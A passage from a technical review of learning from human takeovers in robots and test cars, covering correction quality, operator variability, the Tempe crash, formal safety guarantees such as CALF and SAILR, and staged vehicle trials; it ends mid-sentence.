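People's corrections were often poor. By the reference policy's estimate, the actions they took during takeovers implied about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.9 times for complete demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers moved the robot further from success.

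Q-OIL, the training method in the same paper, therefore uses takeovers mainly as hints about what to explore. It adds a bonus to the reward for each human action. With an ordinary critic, the bonus would leak backwards. If the bonus is 0.5 and the discount is 0.99, the action that got the robot stuck could gain up to 0.495, and the learner would have a reason to get stuck again. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, has the target

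r + b + γ Q_task(s′, π(s′))

where b is the bonus and Q_task is the critic without bonuses. The human's action gets the bonus, and the steps before it get nothing. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less.

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL performed best, while RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. With a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts. The best competing method never succeeded, although it used more human control during training. A driver's panicked swerve would also earn the bonus, so a team using Q-OIL in a car should first remove the corrections that the driver regrets.

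### The same person, a different moment

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of failed robot attempts. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames (a third of a second). For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds). At ten steps per second, 3.3 seconds is 33 steps, more than twice the length of EIL's window.

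These operators were watching recordings with nothing at stake, so a driver on a road might be more consistent. But a driver also gets tired and sees each situation only once.

An ordinary critic estimates the average future reward of an action, which hides this variation. GAINS estimates the whole range of outcomes. In this invented example, each action has five equally likely results:

| Action | Possible totals | Average | Average of the worst two |
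|---|---|---|---|
| Stay well clear of the kerb | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Cut close to the kerb | −1, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

Cutting close to the kerb gives a better result on average, but it goes badly one time in five, perhaps because the driver takes over. GAINS samples several actions from the policy, averages the lower part of each action's range of estimated outcomes, and executes the action with the highest average, so here it would stay clear of the kerb. It also discards the highest estimates when it calculates the critic's targets, because critics tend to overestimate.

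In the simulated tests, real people decided when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections. On a long box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, well ahead of RLIF. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by about 13%, and the robot averaged 28 more safety violations during training. On two tasks with real robots, where people also supplied the corrections, GAINS passed 90% success within an hour.

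Zhang and colleagues did not vary how consistent the operators were, so the better results may come partly from a more stable critic, which would help with any noisy data.

### Novice and experienced supervisors

Some of the variation depends on who is watching. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced) to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same four recordings and could step in once per recording by marking a place for the robot to go. The team then continued the simulation to see whether the intervention had helped.

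Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other groups, usually at an obvious sign such as the robot stopping. Experienced supervisors often waited to see whether it would free itself. After a novice intervened, the robot explored about as much of the tunnel as it did without help. It explored significantly more when someone with intermediate or greater experience intervened. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did best when nobody intervened.

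Confidence did not reliably indicate skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, the intermediate group 4.2, and experienced supervisors 6.8.

The evidence is fairly weak. Only five supervisors were experienced, and the statistical test seems to have treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person supplied four. Waiting also did little harm, because a robot stuck in a tunnel can stay stuck for another ten seconds. With a car, taking over early, as novices did, may be better.

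Still, the study suggests that a team should record who was supervising and set the relabelling window separately for each person. Otherwise, a change of driver could be mistaken for a change in the learner. The same driver may also behave differently over time. Zhu and colleagues expect people to become more tolerant as the learner improves, which would make later takeovers rarer and slower.

### Takeovers for comfort

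Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, as they may want to brake later or take a bend a little faster. In the log, this can look exactly like a safety takeover. If the system treats it as one, it will penalise safe driving and relabel the steps before the takeover as bad.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of these voluntary takeovers with 43 people in a moving driving simulator. The car controlled its own speed along a 4.5-kilometre route, and the driver could change it with the pedals or a lever. The system could handle every situation on the route, so the researchers could treat every intervention as a sign of the driver's preference.

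After each drive, the adaptive version adjusted its speed at the places where the driver had used the pedals. It first stretched the driver's correction backwards along the road, to allow for the delay:

d′ = d − 0.5(dₙ − d)

Here d is a position during the correction and dₙ is the position where it ended. If the driver pressed the pedal from 100 to 140 metres, the stretched correction starts at 80 metres. The system limited the shift to three seconds of driving so that a long correction would not overwrite too much of the road before it. It then averaged the driver's speed and its own, because people tend to overreact.

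Drivers intervened 55% of the time with the fixed version and 23% with the adaptive version, counting periods with a changed speed setting. Their general satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone tried the fixed version first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The system also learned from accidental interventions, which the affected drivers found irritating to undo.

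Comfort takeovers are therefore worth learning from, provided that the system can recognise them. Schwager and colleagues recommend classifying each intervention automatically and acting only on those that a driver repeats over several drives. For a safety driver, a short list of tags should be enough:

| Tag | Example | What training should do | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The car drifts towards a barrier | Apply the penalty, relabel the steps before it and learn from the correction | As a safety takeover |
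| Comfort | The car brakes earlier than the driver likes | Learn a mild preference for the driver's action, without marking the learner's as bad | Separately |
| Unrelated | The driver lets an ambulance pass | Store what happened, with no penalty | Separately |
| Accidental | The driver's knee knocks the wheel | Leave it out | Separately |
| Unknown | The driver cannot remember | Store what happened, without relabelling | As a safety takeover |

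An unknown takeover is handled cautiously in both columns, so the learner isn't taught to avoid driving that may have been fine and the car doesn't appear safer than it is.

The best time to tag is after the drive, while watching the video. Xue, An and Yan's *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* similarly has people judge whether a request for help was justified, since they can do this without the pressure of acting in real time. The same review can collect LfDI's rating of how far the situation had deteriorated.

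A driver may be tempted to tag a late rescue as a comfort takeover. The system should override the tag if the recording shows that the car was about to hit something. A second person should also tag a sample of the same clips to see how often the two agree.

### The Tempe crash

A safety driver can also miss a takeover. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver in the driver's seat struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

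The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The car was then about 110 metres from her, travelling at roughly 70 kilometres per hour. Uber had turned off emergency braking for when the computer was driving and relied on the safety driver to intervene, but the system was not designed to alert the driver.

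The driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

In a training loop like JIRL's, at ten steps per second, those 5.6 seconds would appear as about 56 steps, almost all with a Null. Relabelling the steps before a takeover would not help much, because the takeover came at the last moment or not at all. The crash would at least be in the data, but if the woman had stepped back in time, the log would contain only apparently approved steps and no sign of a problem. Missed takeovers must therefore be estimated separately, and the risk calculation in the next section also uses that estimate.

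The investigators gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. A camera in the car faced the driver, and managers could review the recordings but rarely did. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in the car.

### Keeping the driver attentive

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could have helped in Tempe by detecting the problem and then triggering an alarm or slowing the car. It is much less useful for showing that a driver is ready to take over. Sun and colleagues report that having eyes on the road and hands on the wheel is only weakly related to taking over safely. Feng describes a driver who glances up when prompted by the car and replies that they are ready. The glance might show understanding or just compliance.

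The system should therefore use the camera to rule drivers out, by returning the "Inattentive" code described earlier. A driver's forward gaze only allows training to continue.

Asking a driver questions might keep them more engaged. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it is unclear whether they took over any better. Questions also take up some of the attention the driver needs for the road.

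The case for short shifts rests mostly on older research. In Norman Mackworth's clock experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a car is more varied than watching a dial, so half an hour is only a cautious starting point. Schwager and colleagues limited their whole session to an hour, partly so that participants could concentrate, but did not test longer ones. A team can find a better limit by repeating the steering-error test at different points in a shift and ending shifts before reactions slow down.

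The reasoning for a second operator is fairly strong, although the evidence comes from the Tempe investigation rather than a controlled comparison. According to the investigators' preliminary report, Uber's driver also had to monitor messages on a screen and tag events for later review. A second person can take over those jobs and speak up when the driver looks away. Two people with the same job might each assume that the other is watching, so the team should make one of them responsible for the road and nothing else.

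## What can be guaranteed about safety during training

An attentive driver misses fewer takeovers, but a takeover helps only if the baseline can still rescue the car once it has control. Every guarantee about training with a fallback depends on some form of this condition.

### Recoverable states

A state is *recoverable* if the baseline can take over there and avoid a crash. These states form the *recoverable set*, which depends on the baseline as well as the car, because a skilled driver can recover from some skids that a simple braking program cannot.

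Suppose the baseline's only response is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, after a delay of τ seconds. At a speed of v metres per second, the number of metres the car needs to stop is

d = vτ + v²/12

| Delay before braking | Distance needed at 50 km/h | Highest recoverable speed 30 metres from an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 16 metres | 68 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 23 metres | 58 km/h |
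| 1.5 seconds | 37 metres | 43 km/h |
| 2.7 seconds | 54 metres | 31 km/h |

At 50 kilometres per hour and 30 metres from an obstacle, the car is in a recoverable state if the driver brakes within half a second, but not if the driver needs a second and a half. The last row uses the average takeover time for drivers who were busy with something else.

The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, but the learner is still driving then and may accelerate. If the speed stays constant, a car travelling at 43 kilometres per hour with a delay of 1.5 seconds needs 30 metres to stop. If the learner accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the driver brakes, the car needs 39 metres. A guarantee has to allow for the worst thing the learner could do before the baseline responds. Limiting the learner's acceleration therefore enlarges the recoverable set, as does a quicker driver.

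The baseline also has to take over in whatever situation the learner has created. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical agent that hands control to a trusted "mentor" policy as soon as a specified bad event occurs. Its safety guarantees require that the mentors never cause such an event, and the paper leaves open how feasible this is when each mentor starts from a situation shaped by other policies' actions. In a car, the specified event would have to be an early warning, such as touching a lane line, because a takeover after a collision comes too late. The agent is also not computable, meaning no program can carry out its calculations exactly.

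### Adding up the missed takeovers

The remaining risk can be roughly estimated by multiplying the rate of dangerous actions by the fraction the driver misses, counting late takeovers as misses. If the learner takes 2 dangerous actions an hour and the driver misses 1% of them, the expected number of unprotected events is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 an hour, or an average of one every 50 hours.

Some of these events will end harmlessly, perhaps because another road user gets out of the way. An event can happen at any point in the first 50 hours. If the events occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 18% in the first 10 hours and 63% over all 50.

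Training reduces the number of dangerous actions but does not make the driver more attentive. The miss rate may even rise as takeovers become rare and the driver has less reason to watch. If dangerous actions fall from 2 an hour to 0.2 while the miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, the team should still expect one unprotected event in 50 hours. The takeover rate would fall by 91%, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in safety.

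Multiplying two averages can also understate the risk. Suppose half the training takes place by day, when the learner takes 1 dangerous action an hour and the driver misses 0.5% of them, and half at night, when the learner takes 3 an hour and the driver misses 1.5%. The averages are still 2 an hour and 1%, which would give one unprotected event in 50 hours. The true rate is one in 40 hours, because the driver misses a larger share of dangerous actions at night, when there are more of them.

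The miss rate is also hard to establish. In the closed-track test with deliberate steering errors, a driver would have to catch about 300 in a row before the team could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1%. The result would apply only to errors like the ones in the test.

### What a learner can gain by asking for help

A mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions rather than on these measured rates. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a learner can ask a mentor less and less often without becoming unsafe. One of the paper's examples is a robotic vehicle with a human driver who can take over in emergencies.

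At each step, the learner observes its situation and either acts on its own or queries the mentor. If it queries, it takes the action the mentor would take. It never observes how risky its own actions were, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps safely. Regret here, unlike baseline regret, is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus the learner's. It is 0 when the learner is as safe as the mentor, and 1 when the mentor always survives and the learner never does. Ideally, both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question would shrink towards zero as T grows.

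Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that knowledge carries over between similar states. If the mentor chose an action in one state, using it in a similar state reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states, where L is a constant. They prove that this assumption is not enough for a guarantee. If the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question falls to zero, the worst-case regret still approaches 1.

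An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in any other.

Over a million steps, the learner asks 1,000 questions, which can cover at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. With L set to 1, local generalization limits the average risk from each mistake to 0.0025%. The learner's chance of surviving all of them is still only about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to survive.

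A good bound is possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of two actions. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres" has a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of x makes the car brake for a distant obstacle but not a near one. In the proof above, the dimension equals the number of sections, which grows with T.

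When the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. This condition isn't needed when the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

The algorithm that achieves the bound keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and asks the mentor questions at random times to find out which policies match the mentor's behavior. This limits how many mistakes the algorithm makes. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the current state is too far from every earlier state in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

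### When one mistake cannot be undone

In that model, the learner's performance depends on each action separately, but a driving mistake can also leave the car in a worse situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which one action can permanently rule out good outcomes. The paper compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn on a separate run from the same start, so a learner that crashes early loses everything the mentor would have gone on to earn.

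At steps without a question, their algorithm receives a placeholder instead of the mentor's action, just as JIRL's loop receives a Null. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe the state. The exponent is below 1, so the share of steps with a question eventually falls to zero, but it can do so extremely slowly.

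Over a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps per second, the formula allows questions at 3% of steps with one dimension and 53% with ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the ten-dimensional share would take about four million times as many steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of demonstrations would improve the bounds considerably, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

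A safety driver on a road would fail to meet several of the assumptions:

- **The mentor answers before the learner acts.** A driver needs time to react, and the car keeps moving. A slow delivery robot that can stop and wait for an answer comes much closer.
- **The mentor has a fixed policy.** People do not always respond in the same way to the same situation, as the operators who watched repeated videos showed.
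- **The mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class.** Nobody has shown which class contains a particular person's driving.
- **The learner sees the whole state.** As with the child about to run after a ball, the camera may miss something that the driver notices.
- **The learner can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is.** This does not depend on the driver, and Plaut and colleagues describe the detection of unfamiliar situations as a major open problem.

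A driver can also take over without being asked, which the theorem does not include. This may make the car safer than the theorem implies, but the extra safety comes from the driver's attention, and the theorem does not estimate it.

### Calling the baseline when progress stops

To prove that a machine will settle at its goal, control engineers can find a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling until the machine gets there. A swinging pendulum's energy, for example, falls because of friction until the pendulum comes to rest. Such functions are often hard to find, so *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) uses the learner's critic instead and falls back on the baseline when the critic cannot show enough progress.

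CALF's critic estimates the cost still to come, so lower values are better. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It tries to update the critic so that the current estimate is at least ν below the last accepted one. The estimate also has to stay between two limits that grow with the distance from the goal.
2. If it finds such an update, it accepts the new estimate and lets the learner act.
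3. If it does not, it keeps the old critic and executes the baseline's action.

Suppose the first estimate is 10 and ν is 0.5. The estimate has to stay above zero, so at most 19 updates can succeed. After the last one, the baseline stays in control permanently. If the baseline can reach the goal from any state, the combined system will reach it too. The limit matters because, as Osinenko and colleagues point out, switching freely between two controllers that each reach the goal does not guarantee that the combination will.

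In *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to environments with randomness. If the baseline reaches the goal with a probability of at least 95%, so does CALF, even while it is still learning. They also tested CALF on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. With only a few attempts to learn from, CALF had a lower total cost than both PPO and a similar algorithm that never called the baseline.

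In *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues apply much the same switching test as in their later training method, but to an already trained policy. Their result therefore covers deployment rather than training.

The critic's value for the current state passes the test if it exceeds the highest value so far by at least ν. If it fails, the trained policy still acts with probability pλᵗ, where t is the step number and λ is below 1.

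Suppose the value starts at −10 and can never exceed 0, with ν at 0.5, p at 0.8 and λ at 0.9. The value can then pass the test at most 20 times, and random choices add at most 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 steps on average. The trained policy therefore acts for at most 28 steps on average, which is less than three seconds at ten steps per second, and the fallback drives the rest of the time. A λ closer to 1 gives the trained policy more time but delays the fallback's permanent takeover, on which the guarantee depends.

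### Why reaching the goal is not enough for a car

These theorems guarantee that the machine will eventually reach its goal, but not that it will avoid hitting something on the way. They assume that the fallback can reach the goal from every state, so they don't cover a crash from which the machine can't recover. Yaremenko and colleagues present CALF's freedom to explore every action as an advantage. This is reasonable for a small robot in an empty room, but for a car those actions include steering into a barrier.

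Bolychev and colleagues also prove that, under stronger conditions, the machine can stray only a limited distance from its goal. This would help keep a robot within a test area, but it would not prevent a car from hitting a pedestrian close to its destination.

Both CALF and the wrapper need the fallback's action in the same control step. If a safety driver returns Null and the system follows JIRL's rule, the learner drives at exactly the steps the proof assigns to the fallback. Nothing then limits how long the learner drives, so the proof fails.

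A driver who always responded after a short delay would weaken the argument less. The learner can hand over only a limited number of times, so the delays would add a limited number of steps, and the car would still reach its goal eventually if the driver could get there from any state. But the car could leave the recoverable set during a delay, and the driver might then be unable to reach the goal.

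An automatic stop can immediately replace a missing answer, but it guarantees only that the car will come to a standstill, not that it will reach its destination.

### Three bounds on the risk during training

JIRL has no bound on its regret, but theorems for three related methods bound the harm during training. Each bound is the baseline's risk plus a term for dangerous actions that the trigger fails to catch. The examples below use a discount factor γ of 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

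For **EGPO**, whose trigger depends on how likely the expert would be to choose the learner's action, Peng and colleagues prove that

expected failures ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where ε is the highest chance, in any state, that the expert's own action is unsafe. The trigger appears as η, the lowest probability at which the learner's action may go ahead, and K, the size of the largest set of actions that the trigger allows in any state.

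If η is 0.5, K is 1 and the expert makes one unsafe choice in 10,000 steps, the bound is about 1.02 expected failures, which is too high to be useful. To bring it down to about 0.01, the expert would have to make at most one unsafe choice in a million steps. EGPO may be much safer than this in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

The trigger will allow an unsafe action if the expert gives it a high probability. The theorem does not cover EGPO's trial with a person, or training with any other human safety driver, because a human cannot supply these probabilities.

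**TS2C**, whose trigger compares values instead of actions, can also take safety into account. Xue and colleagues subtract w times the safety cost from the reward, and prove that

training cost ≤ baseline's cost + (1 − β)ε/(w(1 − γ)) + G/w

Here ε is the loss in value the trigger allows, β measures how often the baseline takes over, and G is the extra reward the combined system earns compared with the baseline alone.

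Suppose the baseline's cost is 0.01, β is 0.2, ε is 0.01, w is 10 and G is 0.5. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.14. The last term means that a learner may cause more harm than the baseline if it earns enough extra reward, for instance by driving faster. A larger w reduces this term.

Xue and colleagues note that their safety bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), whereas EGPO's grows with the square of that factor. This is a theoretical advantage, but their bound assumes that the baseline's values are known exactly. In practice, a neural network estimates them, and the bound includes no term for its errors.

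**SAILR**, from Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, does include such a term. It estimates the probability of failure if the learner takes one action and the baseline then drives. If this is higher than the estimated risk of letting the baseline drive immediately by more than η, the baseline takes over. The bound is

failure risk ≤ baseline's estimated risk + (σ + η)/(1 − γ)

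where σ limits how far the risk estimate can be too optimistic at any step. With an estimated baseline risk of 0.1% from the start and both σ and η at 0.0001, the bound is 2.1%. If σ is 0.01 instead, the bound exceeds 100% and says nothing.

The limit σ has to hold for every state and action, so a small average error in the estimator is not enough. If the estimator badly underestimates the danger at even one kind of junction, the bound could be useless, even if the learner has never visited such a junction.

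The baseline needs to be safe only from the states in which attempts start. It does not have to be able to rescue the car from every state, because the trigger blocks actions that would add much risk. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as the methods Wagener and colleagues compared it with. They also prove a similar bound for running the trained policy without the baseline, with an extra term for how far training falls short of the best possible result.

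A builder who uses SAILR in a car should add a separate rule that always brakes when the baseline would crash anyway. In such a state, the learner's action adds no risk, so SAILR's trigger leaves the learner in control. Wagener and colleagues designed it this way to let the learner explore where the baseline cannot help. But their measure of risk counts only whether a failure happens, and braking can make an unavoidable crash much less severe.

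### The short horizon of these bounds

All three bounds discount later failures. With γ at 0.99, a crash after 1,000 steps counts for about 0.004% as much as a crash at the start. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes, so a low bound guarantees almost nothing about safety over an hour of driving.

A γ of 0.9999 would cover about 17 minutes, but 1/(1 − γ) would rise to 10,000. To keep the added risk in SAILR's bound at 2%, σ and η together could then be at most two in a million. A team could also divide a long drive into short attempts, but their risks would add up.

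A more practical approach is to base the formal guarantee on a program and treat the safety driver as additional protection. For example, a separate braking program could limit the car's speed so that it can always stop within the distance its sensors can see. With a clear view of 30 metres and a delay of a tenth of a second, the limit would be about 66 kilometres per hour under the braking assumptions above. This guarantee covers only stationary obstacles that the software recognises, on a road with enough grip. The driver has to handle all other hazards, and the team can estimate the remaining risk from the number of dangerous actions and the miss rate.

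| Method | Guarantee | Access to the baseline | Main assumptions | Can a safety driver satisfy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a mentor | The learner does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often | An immediate answer to every question | Similar states need similar actions, the mentor's policy is learnable, and the learner detects every unfamiliar state | Not on a road. More plausible if the machine can stop and wait |
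| CALF | The machine reaches its goal at least as reliably as the baseline guarantees, even during training | An immediate action whenever the critic shows too little progress | The baseline can reach the goal from every state | No, because of reaction time and crashes that end the journey |
| Policy wrapper | The same, but for a policy that has finished training | The same | The same, and the critic's values have an upper limit | No, for the same reasons |
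| EGPO | A limit on expected failures during training | The expert's probability for the learner's action at every step, and an immediate takeover | The expert is very unlikely to act unsafely in any state | No, because a person cannot supply the probabilities |
| TS2C | A limit on training cost, which loosens if the learner earns more reward | The baseline's values and an immediate takeover | The values are exact | No, because a team can only estimate a driver's values |
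| SAILR | A limit on the risk of failure during training | An estimate of the baseline's risk and an immediate takeover | The baseline is safe from the start, and the estimate is never much too optimistic | Partly. A good driver may be safe from the start, but reacts late, and the estimate's worst error is unknown |

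## Running the method on vehicles and judging the result

No theorem covers a car with a safety driver on a road, so a team has to take risks in a sensible order and measure the right things as it goes.

### Five stages and their stopping rules

The sequence below starts where mistakes do the least harm. The numbers are suggestions for a small test vehicle. Before starting, a team should write down the numbers it chooses, because relaxing a limit is tempting once the car seems to be doing well.

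| Stage | What happens | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-train | The learner copies recordings of the safety driver | Its error on unseen recordings has stopped falling, and it completes the route in a simulator | It still leaves the lane in the simulator and more recordings do not help |
| 2. Rehearse takeovers | On a closed track, software adds steering errors at random moments and the driver corrects them | The driver has caught 300 errors without missing one | The driver misses one, or reacts too slowly for the planned speed |
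| 3. Train at low speed | The learner trains on a closed route, slowly enough for the automatic stop to work | Test laps have stopped improving, and the last 20 needed no takeover | The car hits something, the driver misses a takeover, or the same place causes three takeovers in a session |
| 4. Widen the conditions | The team adds one thing at a time, such as speed, traffic or darkness | Takeovers have fallen back to their level before the change | They are still above that level after two hours of driving |
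| 5. Test | A fixed policy drives new routes with the driver aboard, and every takeover counts as a failure | The car has finished the planned number of attempts with few enough failures | A takeover prevents a likely crash |

Stage 2 tests the driver and the takeover switch before anyone depends on them. At one error a minute, 300 errors take five hours, so the test needs several shifts. Each driver has to pass it separately.

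For stage 3, Kendall and colleagues' workflow on the Twizy is a good model. The safety driver chose among four tasks. "Train" added noise to the steering and updated the networks, while "test" ran the policy as it was. "Undo" discarded an attempt and restored the networks to their earlier state, and "done" ended the session. The team continued until the reward in test attempts stopped increasing. Most of the computing happened while the driver was putting the car back in the lane, so it added little time.

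The undo task exists because a driver may end an attempt for reasons unrelated to the learner, most often because another driver wanted to use the road. Because it could also hide bad attempts, a team should keep the recording of every undone attempt and have a second person confirm the reason.

The noise needs tuning with the driver in mind. Kendall and colleagues point out that stronger noise leads to more exploration, but a driver can more easily anticipate gentle noise that soon returns to zero. They also found in their simulator that ending attempts conservatively gave a better policy, so a driver in stage 3 need not let the car get close to the verge.

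Stage 4 adds one condition at a time so that the team can tell what caused any rise in takeovers. On the Tianjin campus, pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles all appeared at once, and the takeover rate jumped at about step 50,000. It had come down again by step 60,000, about 17 minutes of driving later.

In stage 5, the team switches off both the noise and the training and counts every takeover as a failure. The exception is a takeover unrelated to the car's driving, such as one for an ambulance, after which the team should repeat the attempt. This rule can underrate a learner if a nervous driver takes over unnecessarily, but without it the team would have to argue afterwards about whether the car would have recovered.

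### What trials on real vehicles have found

| Trial | Vehicle and task | Driving time in training | Human control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues, 2018 | Renault Twizy on 250 metres of private road | About 15 minutes | None within an attempt, because a takeover ended it | Followed the whole stretch after 11 attempts |
| *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, 2025 | Delivery robot in a corridor and following a person | About 7 minutes per task | Not reported | 80–100% success, depending on the test |
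| The same | Four-legged robot following a person | About 7 minutes | Not reported | 100% success |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Campus vehicle among other road users | About 2 hours 45 minutes | Shown only as a curve | Completed its training route and a second route |

The Twizy trial is now mainly of historical interest. Kendall and colleagues described it as the first time deep reinforcement learning had driven a real car, and it showed that a safety driver's interventions could provide the whole learning signal. The car only had to stay in its lane on one short road, so the trial is little guide to how the method would handle traffic or junctions.

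The robot trials used PVP4Real, which adds an imitation loss to PVP. Each run lasted 2,000 steps at five steps per second, and computation brought the total time to about 15 minutes. In one task, the delivery robot received only colour and depth images and had to travel along a corridor 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and people, some of whom stepped in front of it.

Each test had 20 trials. The delivery robot got past fixed obstacles in 85% of trials and moving people in 90%, and it made every emergency stop. A policy cloned from a similar amount of human driving succeeded in 50%, 45% and 60% of trials on the same tests. The four-legged robot also kept up with a person who turned sharply away, which nobody had done during training, while the cloned policy lost the person every time. The person rarely left the camera's view in the demonstrations used for cloning, so the cloned policy had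 no examples of finding them again.

These results are good evidence that a robot learns more from takeovers than from the same amount of ordinary demonstration. They are weaker evidence about cars, because stopping is safe for a delivery robot in a corridor but may not be for a car in traffic.

The campus trial is the closest of the three to having a safety driver on a road. Li and colleagues combined PVP with a critic that estimates the range of possible outcomes, and used no task reward. The vehicle learned from 240 distance measurements rather than raw images. A separate system computed these from sensor data, and the team added the vehicle's position in the lane and the next 30 points on the route. Between steps 10,000 and 40,000, the vehicle learned to drive straight, but its speed still fluctuated noticeably.

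The trained controller drove a second route it had never practised, where it steered round an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction. Li and colleagues do not give the number of attempts, so a success rate for the real vehicle cannot be calculated. A team planning its own trial would also want to know how many minutes the human drove, and a curve of the takeover rate is a poor substitute for that figure.

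### Learning from takeovers after the drive

In all three trials, the learner changed during the session. PVP4Real updated its networks at every step, and the Twizy did so between attempts, so the supervisor had to keep adjusting to a policy whose behavior might change from one minute to the next.

With *offline retraining*, the policy on the car stays fixed between updates. The car records takeovers, engineers retrain a copy of the model on those recordings, and they release the new version only after it passes its tests. This makes the car more predictable for the driver, and a bad update can be caught in a simulator before it reaches the road. However, feedback is slower, because the new version's own mistakes appear in the data only after it has been driving for a while.

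Researchers now use takeover records in this way to improve large driving models already trained on millions of recorded frames. The takeovers may come from people or from a program, which affects how much a builder can learn from the results.

#### Takeovers by a simulated expert

TakeVLA, which Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, describe, retrains a vision-language-action model that writes a short statement of what it intends to do before it chooses a path. All the takeovers came from a rule-based program in CARLA with full knowledge of the simulated world. The program took over for 2.5 seconds in any of these cases:

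- The program would have slowed down behind another vehicle, but the model had not responded for half a second.
- A collision was less than a second away at constant speed.
- The car was stuck in dense traffic because it had missed its chances to change lane.

During the takeover, the program's actions serve as training targets. The second before has no expert action to copy, so Gao and colleagues train only the model's written statement for that second. If the program took over because a collision was likely, the statement becomes a warning to stop. The model has learned to make its driving match its statements, so an earlier warning should lead to earlier braking.

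The model then practises in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. It loses reward for straying from the expert's path and for hitting anything. Gao and colleagues repeated the whole cycle three times, collecting about 50,000 new samples each time.

On 220 test routes in CARLA, the share completed on time without a violation rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. The average time to collision, a measure of how much room the car leaves itself, rose from 7.2 to about 8.1 seconds. In the first round, plain takeover data accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the success rate, from 64.8% to 68.5%. Adding the earlier warnings and the practice scenes changed the success rate by no more than half a point, or about one route, and mainly increased the time to collision.

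The model did best when takeover samples made up 20% of its training data and worst when they made up all of it. The small learners described earlier did well with half of each batch from takeovers, but a large model already drives competently and so has more to forget.

#### Takeovers by people

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 real takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars had saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. About 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles.

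At each step, this model plans a path for the next six seconds. Suppose a worker steps into the road and the driver brakes two seconds later. The recorded path for those six seconds consists of two seconds of carrying on and four of braking, so a model that copies it learns to wait. Ren and colleagues try to find a better target:

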